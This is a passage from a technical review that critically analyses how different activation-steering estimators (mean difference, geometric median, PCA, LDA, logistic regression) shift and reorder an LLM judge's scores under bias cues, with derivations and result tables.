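Xu and colleagues defend the selection by arguing that a pair whose score does not change contains no scoring failure to explain. The selection is a sensible way to find a direction that moves scores, and steering one cue with another cue's vector moved them more than a random direction did, though less than the matching vector did. But agreement on pairs selected this way is weak evidence that two methods independently found the same thing. A useful control would apply the same two-point rule to harmless paraphrases and check whether the families agree equally well there.

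Other differences in the data push the families apart. Let F be the set of altered answers in the far-off group. The difference between the means of the classifiers' two groups is

(average difference vector in F) + (average unaltered activation for the answers in F − average unaltered activation for all answers)

The second term reflects which answers passed the selection, not the effect of the cue. It is zero only if those answers are typical of the whole set, which they probably are not. The unfavourable reviewer note lowered scores by 2.46 points on commonsense questions and by 1.03 on biomedical ones, so commonsense questions are likely to be overrepresented in F. A classifier can then use the topic of the question to help separate the groups. The other family avoids this problem because each difference vector compares an answer with its own unaltered version.

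The distance rule also changes the direction, even before a classifier is trained. In the earlier example, unaltered activations have standard deviations of 4 and 1. If a cue moves half of the answers by (4, 0) and the other half by (0, 4), the mean shift is (2, 2). If we ignore all other variation, the first half lies one standard deviation from the centre and the second half four, so a cutoff at two standard deviations keeps only the second half. The mean shift of the remaining answers is (0, 4), which is 45 degrees away from (2, 2).

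The rule thus favours directions in which unaltered activations vary little. LDA does the same when it multiplies by Σ⁻¹, so the selection rule and the classifier tend to rotate the estimated direction the same way. At layer 25 the rule excluded about a fifth of the biased activations, which limits the effect there, but at layer 5 it excluded two thirds.

The classifiers' directions would differ from the mean difference even on identical data, because classifiers use some coordinates to cancel noise in others. The angles of 50 to 57 degrees between the families reflect both this difference and the effects of selection. Running all six estimators on the same pairs, with and without the distance rule, would separate the two causes.

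### The same comparison on other data

Herbster and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the estimation method, because they computed a logistic regression direction and a mean difference direction from the same activations. For each trait they had 50 scenarios, each with one response written under an aligned system prompt and one under a malicious prompt. They averaged activations over all tokens in each response and compared the two directions at every layer.

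| Trait | Model | Average cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 37° |

Even the lowest of these cosines is well above the 0.62 that Xu and colleagues found for the same two estimators. Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to honest and dishonest responses overlapping more in Qwen. When groups overlap, rotating the boundary to get difficult cases right improves the classifier more. Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be preferable for overlapping groups, although the cosines alone cannot show which direction steers better.

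Their results suggest that different data accounts for part of the gap in Xu and colleagues' judges, but the two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Averaging over a whole response removes much of the token-to-token variation, which leaves less noise for a classifier to cancel. Only 100 activations per trait also provide little information about how noise is correlated across coordinates, so a regularised classifier's direction may stay near the mean difference. A system prompt that tells a model to be dismissive probably changes its activations far more than a note at the end of an answer does.

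A third set of cosines does not fit the division into two families at all. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect when someone is steering them, and tested whether this worked for vectors from different estimators. For Gemma 2 9B they report how closely each vector agreed with the mean difference between a prompt about a concept and a set of neutral words:

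| Estimator | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | 0.937 |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 |
| SVM | 0.799 |
| PCA | 0.287 |
| LDA | 0.241 |
| Random direction | 0.002 |

Here logistic regression and the SVM are much closer to the mean difference than PCA is, whereas in the judges PCA had a cosine of 0.94 with the mean difference. LDA also differs from the other classifiers. Its cosine with the mean difference is 0.241 (76 degrees), while that of logistic regression is 0.856 (31 degrees). If both figures hold for the same concept, LDA and logistic regression are at least 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is at most 0.71, compared with 0.95 in the judges.

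Only the geometric median agrees closely with the mean in both studies. PCA and LDA depend most on choices that their names don't specify, such as whether to subtract the mean and how much to regularise. A cosine measured for either method in one study therefore does not reliably predict the result in another.

### Agreement among the difference vectors

A direction is easier to estimate when the difference vectors already point the same way. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour has a dataset of questions with two possible answers, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun computed a mean difference at layer 13 from 250 contrast pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

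For each behaviour, Braun averaged the cosine between the individual difference vectors and their mean. Behaviours with a higher average tended to have a larger steering effect and fewer questions on which steering pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These reversals made up about a third of all cases, and between 3% and 50% for individual behaviours.

The average cosine has a simple meaning when all the difference vectors have the same length ℓ. The average of d·μ is ‖μ‖², so the average cosine is

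c = ‖μ‖²/(ℓ‖μ‖) = ‖μ‖/ℓ

This is the fraction of a typical difference vector's length that survives averaging. It also determines how many pairs one needs. The total variance is T = ℓ² − ‖μ‖², and putting this into the earlier formula gives the cosine between mean differences from two separate samples of n pairs:

1 / (1 + (1/c² − 1)/n)

With 100 pairs, this is 0.97 for c = 0.5 but only 0.81 for c = 0.2. Likewise, Braun found that the vectors for more steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs. For most behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs, which included those 150.

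Braun also compared how well the two groups of activations separate along the mean difference, LDA and logistic regression directions, measured by the gap between the group means in standard deviations. Behaviours with a wide gap along the mean difference were easier to steer and tended to have a wide gap along the logistic regression direction. The gaps along the LDA and logistic regression directions were also correlated, but the correlation between LDA and the mean difference was not statistically significant. A behaviour that separates well along the LDA direction may therefore separate badly along the mean difference.

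For one of the behaviours that were hard to steer, the groups overlapped heavily along the mean difference but not at all along the LDA direction. With 4,096 coordinates per activation, this perfect separation is no evidence that LDA found a clean representation that the mean difference missed, because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers.

Two directions can steer about equally well without agreeing closely. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the rest. Results for individual questions matched much less well, so vectors with similar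 averages could succeed on different questions.

Adding an instruction to the prompts changes every pair in much the same way, so the difference vectors became more alike. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference vector in most datasets. However, steering did not improve. Agreement among the difference vectors helps predict which behaviours a vector can steer, but making the pairs more uniform does not make a behaviour easier to steer.

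## Measuring a score shift and a preserved ranking

Xu and colleagues use a score shift (W1), a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) and a valid-output rate to measure the effect of steering. A direction can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The cosines between the estimated directions do not show how steering with any of them changes a judge's scores.

### Three measures

W1 is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the scores with and without steering. For two lists of equal length, we sort each from lowest to highest, pair the scores by position and average the absolute differences.

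To compute Spearman's ρ, we pair the two scores for each answer and replace every score with its rank in its own list. Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they span. We then compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

Suppose a judge gives five answers the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

| Effect of steering | Steered scores | W1 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every score by two | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 1 |
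| Squeezes the scores together | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Reverses the order | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 0 | −1 |

Reversing the order changes the scores by 2.4 points on average, but W1 is zero because the list still contains the same five numbers. Squeezing gives the largest shift and leaves the judge with only two different scores. This loss lowers ρ only slightly. For comparison, swapping only the scores of two neighbouring answers would give a ρ of 0.90. If every answer got a 3, W1 would be 3 and ρ would be undefined because the scores would not vary.

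W1 also has no sign, so it has to be read with the change in the mean. The two are equal in size when the whole distribution moves one way. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unfavourable cues lowered the mean by 0.853 and gave a W1 of 0.863, so almost all of the movement was downward.

The valid-output rate is the share of steered runs in which the judge produces a whole number from 1 to 10. Outputs such as "Score: high", "7–8" and 11 are invalid. Xu and colleagues drop these outputs before they compute W1 and ρ, which can hide damage to the judge's scoring. Suppose steering changes scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, so that ρ is 0. If the last output were invalid instead of a 1, ρ over the remaining four scores would be 1.

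Dropping failed outputs may bias Xu and colleagues' steering results, because the outputs that fail under steering may be the ones that would otherwise have been ranked wrongly. They argue that dropping failures causes no bias, since fewer than 3% of outputs fail and the failures look similar with and without a cue, but those figures come from judges without steering. Their steering experiments allow up to 7% of outputs to fail.

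### Why a constant push can change the order

Steering adds the same vector αv to every activation, so one might expect every score to move by the same amount. Let s(h) be the judge's score before rounding, for instance the average of the ten possible scores weighted by their probabilities. For a small push,

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α g(h)·v

where g is the gradient introduced with the classifiers, written g(h) because it can differ between answers. If g were the same for every answer, all the scores would shift together and keep their order.

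It varies because the later layers are not linear. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) works this out for a single feed-forward block, whose output changes by about A(h)Δh when its input changes by Δh, with

A(h) = W₂ diag(φ′(W₁h)) W₁

Here W₁ and W₂ are the block's weight matrices, and φ is the function the block applies to each hidden unit between them. If φ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, its slope φ′ is 1 for the units active on this input and 0 for the others. The same push therefore passes through different units for different answers.

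A push can change the ranking of answers even if it changes the odds between scores by the same factor for every answer. Suppose the judge puts nearly all its probability on 5 for one answer and splits it equally between 3 and 8 for another, so the averages are about 5 and 5.5. A push that makes 3 nine times as likely as 8 lowers the second average to 3.5. The first stays near 5 because the judge had given lower scores almost no probability.

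The effect of a push of length one on a particular answer's score is k = g(h)·v. The average of k across answers sets the average shift in scores, and differences in k between answers disrupt the ranking. For example, if two answers score 6 and 7 and have k = −0.2 and k = −0.6, a push of length α = 2.5 brings both to 5.5, and a stronger push reverses their order.

If k is unrelated to the original score, then the correlation between the unrounded scores with and without steering is

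1/√(1 + (cD/σ)²)

where D is the size of the average shift, σ is the standard deviation of the original scores, and c is the standard deviation of k divided by the size of its average. The table uses σ = 1.5, about the value in Xu and colleagues' data.

| Average shift D | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2 points | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 3 points | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

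Spearman's ρ would be slightly lower if the scores were roughly bell-shaped. Neither α nor the length of v appears in the formula. Within this approximation, the directions with the smallest c best preserve the ranking at a given shift.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports how often steering pushes questions the wrong way, which gives a rough idea of how large c can be. If k is normally distributed, c ≈ 0.5 for a behaviour with 3% of questions reversed and c ≈ 2.3 for one with a third reversed. But those behaviours involve choosing between two answers, so a judge's scores may vary less or more.

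Rounding further distorts the ranking by creating ties. Unrounded scores of 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2 are still in the right order, but they round to the squeezed list 3, 3, 4, 4, 4. The limits of the scale can also create ties. If scores stop at 1, lowering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by three points gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, so W1 is 1.8 instead of 3 and ρ falls to 0.71. If the judge prints 0 instead, the output is invalid.

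Xu and colleagues' judges print the most probable score rather than a rounded average, so scores can also jump. For the answer split between 3 and 8, a tiny push could change the printed score by five points.

### What the estimators leave out

None of the six estimators uses g. They work from activations and, for the classifiers, group labels. Xu and colleagues' two-point threshold uses the score only to decide which pairs to include, so a pair that lost six points counts no more than one that lost two.

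*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mean difference can include very sensitive directions along with stable ones. The paper measures how sharply a loss curves as the steering vector changes, where the loss is low if the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen token. It shows that the main part of this curvature depends on how strongly the later layers amplify a push, which varies between inputs. The mean difference does not account for this amplification.

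In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 15 most sensitive directions typically accounted for 1% to 5% of the mean difference's squared length. Removing them left a vector whose cosine similarity with the original was above 0.974, but the curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of four. The mean and the geometric median could therefore have different effects on the output despite their cosine similarity of 0.98.

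The formula alone does not justify Azizi and colleagues' interpretation of high curvature as a sign of erratic effects. The main part of the curvature is roughly the average of the squared effects, which equals the square of the average effect plus their variance. A direction that moves every input strongly in the same way would therefore also have high curvature.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how strongly the steered model expressed the behaviour. The predictors that worked in Braun's thesis were instead the gap between groups, measured in standard deviations, and the agreement among difference vectors.

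### The strength search

For each combination of cue, layer and direction, Xu and colleagues look for the α that gives the largest W1 while meeting two limits:

- **Valid outputs.** At least 93% of the steered runs must give a readable score.
- **Ranking.** ρ must be at least as high as for a text edit with a similar purpose, such as adding the reviewer note to the answer.

The ranking limit differs between cues because some text edits disturb the ranking more than others. On the test answers, the text edit gave a ρ of 0.51 for peer opinion, 0.61 for the author's identity, 0.70 for citations, 0.72 for length and 0.76 for revision. The limit therefore allows a peer-opinion vector to disturb the ranking much more than a revision vector, so the largest permitted shifts for the two cues are not directly comparable.

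The search has three steps:

1. Start at α = 1 and double it until the result breaks one of the limits.
2. Bisect the interval between the last permitted strength and the first forbidden one until it is no more than 0.1 wide.
3. Try random strengths up to 5 below this boundary, using simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse value so that it does not get stuck.

If the boundary is at 23.8, for example, the first step tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the second needs eight more trials. The third step helps because scores are whole numbers, so W1 can stay flat over a range of strengths and then jump. According to Xu and colleagues, each combination takes roughly 100 forward passes. On a subsample, the search came within 2% of the best strength found by exhaustive search.

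Doubling and bisection work reliably only if the measures are monotone, meaning that they never change direction as α grows. W1 was monotone in 97% of the combinations, the valid-output rate in 99% and ρ in 93%. When ρ is not monotone, the search can stop at a temporary dip and miss larger values of α that meet both limits. The local search cannot find these values because it only covers the range below the boundary.

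Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a possible reason for such dips. They proved that in a simplified transformer steered with the mean difference, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α increases. The peak comes at a different strength for each context. They also tested their predictions on eleven language models. A judge's probability of printing a 4 could therefore peak at different strengths for different answers, so the ranking might get worse and then partly recover.

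The search also assumes that the best strength lies at one of the limits. Xu and colleagues write in their main text that the 93% limit applies at the highest strengths, but in an appendix they write that the ranking limit is the one that matters. Some of the chosen strengths seem to be close to neither limit. For example, one peer-opinion vector had a ρ of 0.71 on the test answers, well above the text edit's 0.51, and 99% of its outputs were valid.

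For undoing a bias, Xu and colleagues measure the share of the cue's shift that steering removes:

1 − W1(steered, original)/W1(biased, original)

This measure cannot keep rising with α, because too strong a correction overshoots. If a cue lowers scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, then raising every score by one, two or three points leaves a W1 of 1, 0 or 1, respectively. The best strength can therefore lie well inside the limits, and a search near the boundary would miss it.

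### Comparing directions at equal effect

Scaling all vectors to length one makes α the distance that an activation moves, but the same distance can have very different effects on the score. Suppose k averages −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for direction A, and −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.025 for direction B. With σ = 1.5 as before, the formula gives:

| | Shift at α = 10 | Correlation at α = 10 | α for a shift of 2 | Correlation at a shift of 2 |
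|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 2 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Direction B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 40 | 0.83 |

At equal α, direction B seems gentler because it hardly moves the scores. At an equal shift it does more damage to the ranking.

A fair comparison of two directions can hold either the shift or ρ fixed and compare the other. Plotting ρ against the shift over the whole range of strengths is better, because the two curves can cross. The valid-output rate should be compared in the same way, because ρ could stay high if a direction made the outputs for difficult cases unreadable and so removed them from the calculation.

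Xu and colleagues' comparison of steering with text edits shows how much matching can matter. With the standard reviewer note, the peer-opinion edit gave a W1 of 1.66 and the best steering vector gave 3.43, so steering looked about twice as strong. They then varied the strength of the edit and took the largest shift it produced while keeping ρ at or above 0.58, the value for steering. This raised the edit's W1 to 2.18 and cut steering's advantage from 106% to 57%.

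They also repeated the test of undoing bias with the same limit, ρ ≥ 0.85, for every cue. Steering then removed 38% to 45% of the shift, compared with 52% to 62% under the original limits. Both tests compare steering with text edits, but neither compares the three estimators at equal ρ.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tests every method on the same grid of strengths, each set as a fraction of the token's activation length. It reports each method's best concept score among settings where fluency and adherence to the prompt both exceed 85%. Like Xu and colleagues' limits, this threshold excludes settings that ruin the output, but methods that pass it may still damage the output by different amounts.

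*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead scales its vector using a bound on how much the output probabilities can change, measured by KL divergence. This is closer to matching by effect, although KL divergence does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

### Angle and length

Adding αv usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. For a unit vector v and α = 5, an activation of length 10 perpendicular to v turns by 27 degrees and grows by 12%, while one of length 20 turns by 14 degrees and grows by 3%.

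The change in length also depends on how the activation already lies relative to v. If h has length r and a cosine of q with v, then

‖h + αv‖² = r² + 2αrq + α²

With r = 10 and α = 5, the new length is 12.4 if q = 0.3 and 9.7 if q = −0.3. Two estimators can therefore change the length by different amounts at the same α because their vectors are at different angles to the component that all the activations share.

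*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the effects of angle and length in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers trained on activations scaled to length one did almost as well as classifiers trained on the original activations, while those given only the length did little better than chance. The concepts were therefore encoded mainly in the angle. Xu and colleagues found something similar for bias. Below the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the unfavourable cues changed the average activation length by less than 2%.

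Length still affected how well the steered models worked. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed cosine with the steering vector and varied only their length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the intended behaviour varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information unrelated to the concept, but they did not test this explanation directly.

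Aparin and Gaintseva compared ways of applying the vector by adjusting each method until it reached the same cosine, either on average or for every token. A constant α turns activations by more similar angles in models where activation length varies less. At the last prompt token, the standard deviation of activation length was 8% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Uneven angles could add to the spread of k, so the same estimator might preserve rankings less well in Gemma for this reason alone.

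They used the mean difference throughout, and their way of matching would not work for comparing estimators. A cosine of 0.5 with the PCA vector and a cosine of 0.5 with a classifier direction describe different changes to the activation, and one may shift the judge's scores more than the other, so estimators have to be matched on the scores.

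## What each estimator did to the judge's scores

Xu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with three of their six estimators: the geometric median, PCA and a logistic regression classifier. PCA usually moved the judge's scores the most, and the geometric median usually preserved their ranking best. But the steering used different layers and strengths for the three estimators, and the median may have disrupted the ranking less only because it moved the scores less.

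### Adding the vector to unaltered answers

The test covers six cues. Five lower scores, and the sixth, a note that someone had carefully revised the answer, raises them. For each cue and estimator, Xu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on a development set and measured the result on test answers. The "limit" column gives the ρ of the matching text edit on the same answers.

| Cue | Estimator | W1 | ρ | Limit on ρ | Valid outputs | Layer | α |
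|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | Geometric median | 1.33 | 0.708 | 0.514 | 99.3% | 7 | 5.00 |
| | Classifier | 1.74 | 0.627 | 0.514 | 100% | 15 | 5.70 |
| | PCA | 3.43 | 0.584 | 0.514 | 94.8% | 31 | 75.75 |
| Author's identity | Geometric median | 1.89 | 0.732 | 0.610 | 98.2% | 30 | 22.50 |
| | Classifier | 2.35 | 0.689 | 0.610 | 98.5% | 28 | 33.00 |
| | PCA | 2.65 | 0.643 | 0.610 | 96.1% | 31 | 58.20 |
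| Citations | Geometric median | 1.21 | 0.716 | 0.696 | 93.8% | 31 | 23.84 |
| | Classifier | 1.62 | 0.780 | 0.696 | 94.8% | 30 | 62.36 |
| | PCA | 0.84 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 100% | 15 | 8.94 |
| Length | Geometric median | 0.88 | 0.785 | 0.723 | 99.5% | 25 | 12.40 |
| | Classifier | 1.12 | 0.748 | 0.723 | 98.0% | 18 | 8.50 |
| | PCA | 1.46 | 0.701 | 0.723 | 95.8% | 31 | 53.00 |
| Revision | Geometric median | 0.49 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 100% | 7 | 2.19 |
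| | Classifier | 0.80 | 0.803 | 0.757 | 100% | 18 | 7.70 |
| | PCA | 1.13 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 100% | 31 | 35.53 |
| Revision (favourable) | Geometric median | 0.54 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 100% | 22 | 8.80 |
| | Classifier | 0.67 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 100% | 25 | 12.00 |
| | PCA | 0.85 | 0.788 | 0.812 | 98.6% | 31 | 18.40 |
| Average | Geometric median | 1.06 | 0.76 | | | | |
| | Classifier | 1.38 | 0.74 | | | | |
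| | PCA | 1.73 | 0.71 | | | | |

For every cue except citations, PCA gave the largest shift and the geometric median gave the highest ρ. For citations, the classifier gave both the largest shift and the highest ρ, and PCA gave the smallest shift.

The text edits had an average W1 of 0.91 and an average ρ of 0.69, so on average all three estimators moved the scores further than the text edits did and disturbed the ranking less. However, the median's vectors for peer opinion and revision moved the scores less than the corresponding notes did.

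Unaltered test answers averaged 5.71, so the largest shift in the table, a drop of 3.43, leaves an average of about 2.3, close to the bottom of the judge's scale. Many answers must then share the few lowest scores, and these ties lower ρ whichever direction caused them.

According to Xu and colleagues, PCA had the strongest effect on the judge's scores, the geometric median had the mildest, and the classifier fell in between. They report the same order when they average over the six cues at each layer.

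### Subtracting the vector from biased answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to undo three of the biases by subtracting the vector. They used only answers whose score had fallen by at least two points when the cue was present. Here ρ compares the corrected scores with the scores of the unaltered answers.

| Cue | Estimator | Share of the shift removed | ρ | Layer | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | Geometric median | 47% | 0.71 | 22 | 9.6 |
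| | Classifier | 56% | 0.65 | 23 | 12.4 |
| | PCA | 61% | 0.67 | 29 | 48.2 |
| Citations | Geometric median | 49% | 0.84 | 25 | 18.3 |
| | Classifier | 62% | 0.81 | 28 | 54.7 |
| | PCA | 56% | 0.79 | 27 | 31.2 |
| Revision | Geometric median | 41% | 0.86 | 20 | 3.9 |
| | Classifier | 52% | 0.83 | 24 | 6.5 |
| | PCA | 48% | 0.83 | 29 | 21.8 |

The median again moved the scores least and had the highest ρ each time. PCA no longer led, because the classifier removed more of the shift for citations and revision, though PCA beat the classifier on both measures for peer opinion. Even the best result, which removed 62% of the shift, left a sizeable error. These answers had all lost at least two points, so the remaining W1 is at least 0.76.

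As a baseline, Xu and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite the altered answers neutrally, for example by taking out the claim about reviewers. The rewrites removed only 9% to 15% of the shift, and ρ was 0.56 for peer opinion, 0.74 for citations and 0.77 for revision. Since the rewrites changed the scores so little, these values are probably close to ρ for the uncorrected answers. If so, all nine vectors brought the ranking closer to the original.

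That makes the median's high ρ more informative here than when the vector is added to unaltered answers. A vector with almost no effect would leave ρ near 1 when added to unaltered answers. But subtracting it from biased answers would not restore the ranking that the bias had disturbed, so a weak effect alone could not have produced the median's high values.

The caption for these results describes them as coming from the test set, but Xu and colleagues explain elsewhere that they used the same pairs to estimate the directions. To check for overfitting, they divided the pairs into five parts, estimated the direction on four of them and corrected the answers in the fifth. They report the outcome only for the best estimator for each cue:

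| Cue | Same pairs | Held-out pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | With ρ of at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 62% | 54% ± 4 | 42% |
| Peer opinion | 61% | 51% ± 3 | 38% |
| Revision | 52% | 45% ± 6 | 45% |

The last column comes from a separate test that used the same limit on ρ for every cue. Under that limit, the neutral rewrites removed 6% to 10%.

Xu and colleagues give only standard deviations to show how much their vectors' effects on the scores vary. When undoing a bias, PCA and the classifier differ by 4 to 6 percentage points, about as much as the results vary from one held-out part to another. The median trails the best estimator by 11 to 14 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but a proper test would need the spread of the difference between two estimators on the same held-out answers.

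The correction test also leaves out answers that need no correction. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested steering on both biased and correct verdicts from judges that prefer their own writing. Three of its four steering vectors reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, but the vectors had trouble preserving verdicts that were already correct. Xu and colleagues trained a detector that predicts which answers the judge will mark down, with an AUROC of 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but they did not use it to decide when to steer.

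### Random vectors and vectors for other cues

A large enough push in any direction might disrupt the scores. To check, Xu and colleagues took the best setting for each of the six cues and replaced the vector with a random one of the same length, keeping the layer and strength the same. They repeated this five times for each cue. For four of the cues, they also tried the vectors of the other three in that group. The table gives W1 for each.

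| Cue | Matching vector | Other cues' vectors (average) | Random vectors (average) | Random vectors (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Length | 1.46 | – | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Revision (favourable) | 0.85 | – | 0.14 | 0.25 |

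The matching vectors moved the scores 6 to 11 times as far as the average random vector of the same length. Random vectors also left ρ at 0.95 or above and at least 99% of outputs valid. These results rule out the possibility that any push of that length would have had the same effect. In their main text, Xu and colleagues claim a factor of at least ten at every layer, but the factor reaches ten only for peer opinion, and they report the control at only one layer per cue.

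But a random vector is a weak control. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that it matches the estimated direction only in scale. Suppose the judge's score responds mainly to eight of the 4,096 dimensions. A random vector has on average 8/4,096 of its squared length in those eight, so adding one of length 75.75 moves the activation only about 3.3 units within them.

*SteerCheck* therefore adds two stronger controls. One draws random directions from the top eight principal components of the activations. The other reverses the sign of each difference vector at random before averaging, which keeps the pairs and the estimator but removes any consistent shift.

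The sign-reversal control would work for the mean and the geometric median but not for PCA without mean subtraction. Reversing a difference vector d leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so this version of PCA would return the same line. For PCA, difference vectors from harmless paraphrases would make a better control.

Xu and colleagues used the substitution test to check whether their vectors simply push the judge towards low numbers. They argue that if so, one cue's vector would work as well as another's. This does not quite follow, because some vectors could push harder than others, but the results also count against that possibility.

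Per unit of strength, the revision vector moved the scores by 0.032 points, and the peer-opinion and identity vectors each moved them by about 0.045. If the vectors differed only in how strongly they pushed the scores towards low numbers, the peer-opinion and identity vectors should each have moved the scores by about 1.6 points at the strength chosen for revision. The average over the three substitutes would then be at least 1.08, even if the citation vector had no effect, but the measured average was 0.51. This calculation assumes that the shift is proportional to strength, which is only roughly true for whole-number scores, but the discrepancy is large.

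The citation row is less convincing. Xu and colleagues describe the substitution test as using PCA vectors at layer 31, but the 1.62 for the matching vector came from the classifier at layer 30. The 0.71 from other cues' vectors is only slightly smaller than PCA's best result for citations, which was 0.84 at layer 15.

Neither control compares the estimators with one another, because Xu and colleagues ran them only for the best vector for each cue.

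### Is the median gentler, or only pushed less?

For five of the six cues, the order of the estimators by ρ is exactly the reverse of their order by shift. Pushing a single direction at three different strengths would produce the same pattern. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) similarly found that, in two Gemma models at one fixed layer, side effects generally grew with the intended effect for methods with an adjustable strength.

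The search should have pushed every estimator to its limits, but several results for the median lie well inside them. Its peer-opinion vector had a ρ of 0.708 against a limit of 0.514, and its vector for the author's identity had a ρ of 0.732 against a limit of 0.610. On average, the median finished 0.08 above the limit on ρ, the classifier 0.06 and PCA 0.03. It is unclear why the search stopped so early for the median, though a temporary dip in ρ on the development answers could have ended it.

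The push along PCA's vectors was sometimes too strong. On the test answers, its length vector had a ρ of 0.701, below the limit of 0.723, and its favourable revision vector had a ρ of 0.788, below the limit of 0.812. Both settings presumably met the limits on the development answers. They count towards PCA's five wins, but a weaker push that met the limit would probably have moved the scores less.

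Steering strengths chosen to stay within a limit often exceed it on new data. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used the mean difference to steer four models towards and away from seven behaviours, choosing strengths that kept the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a fixed limit. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on held-out data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Raj had required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to meet the limit, a safety margin that Xu and colleagues do not describe using.

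The earlier approximation for how ρ falls as the shift grows gives a rough way to put the estimators on an equal footing. It implies that 1/ρ² − 1 is proportional to the square of the shift, so for a shift of one point

estimated ρ = 1/√(1 + (1/ρ² − 1)/W1²)

where ρ and W1 on the right are the measured values. For peer opinion with PCA, 1/0.584² − 1 = 1.93. Dividing by 3.43² gives 0.16, and the estimated ρ is 0.93.

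| Cue | Geometric median | Classifier | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Author's identity | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Length | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Revision | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Revision (favourable) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

By these estimates, the median is the least gentle of the three for every cue except citations. The exact values are not very reliable. Rounding lowers ρ somewhat even when shifts are small, which makes an estimator with small shifts look worse than it is. If half the answers, picked at random, dropped by one point, the shift would be 0.5 and ρ would be about 0.95. The median's revision vector had a ρ of 0.805 at about that shift, so rounding explains only part of its low estimate.

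For the revision cue, too, PCA moved the scores more than twice as far as the median did, while changing the ranking by about the same amount. All three estimators had a ρ between 0.800 and 0.805. If Xu and colleagues used all 2,700 of their test questions, the standard error of a ρ of 0.8 would be about 0.007, so a difference of 0.005 means very little.

### The last layer

All five of PCA's wins came at layer 31, the model's last layer (counting from zero), and its one poor result came at layer 15. Across all estimators, the nine results from layers 28 to 31 have an average shift of 1.84, compared with 0.93 for the nine from earlier layers.

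The layer alone does not explain why PCA won, since Xu and colleagues picked the best layer for each estimator separately. Their averages by layer allow a rough comparison at layer 31, where the three estimators had an average shift of 1.75 for peer opinion. If that average covers the same test answers as PCA's shift of 3.43, the median and the classifier averaged only about 0.9. PCA therefore seems to have had an effect at layer 31 that the others did not.

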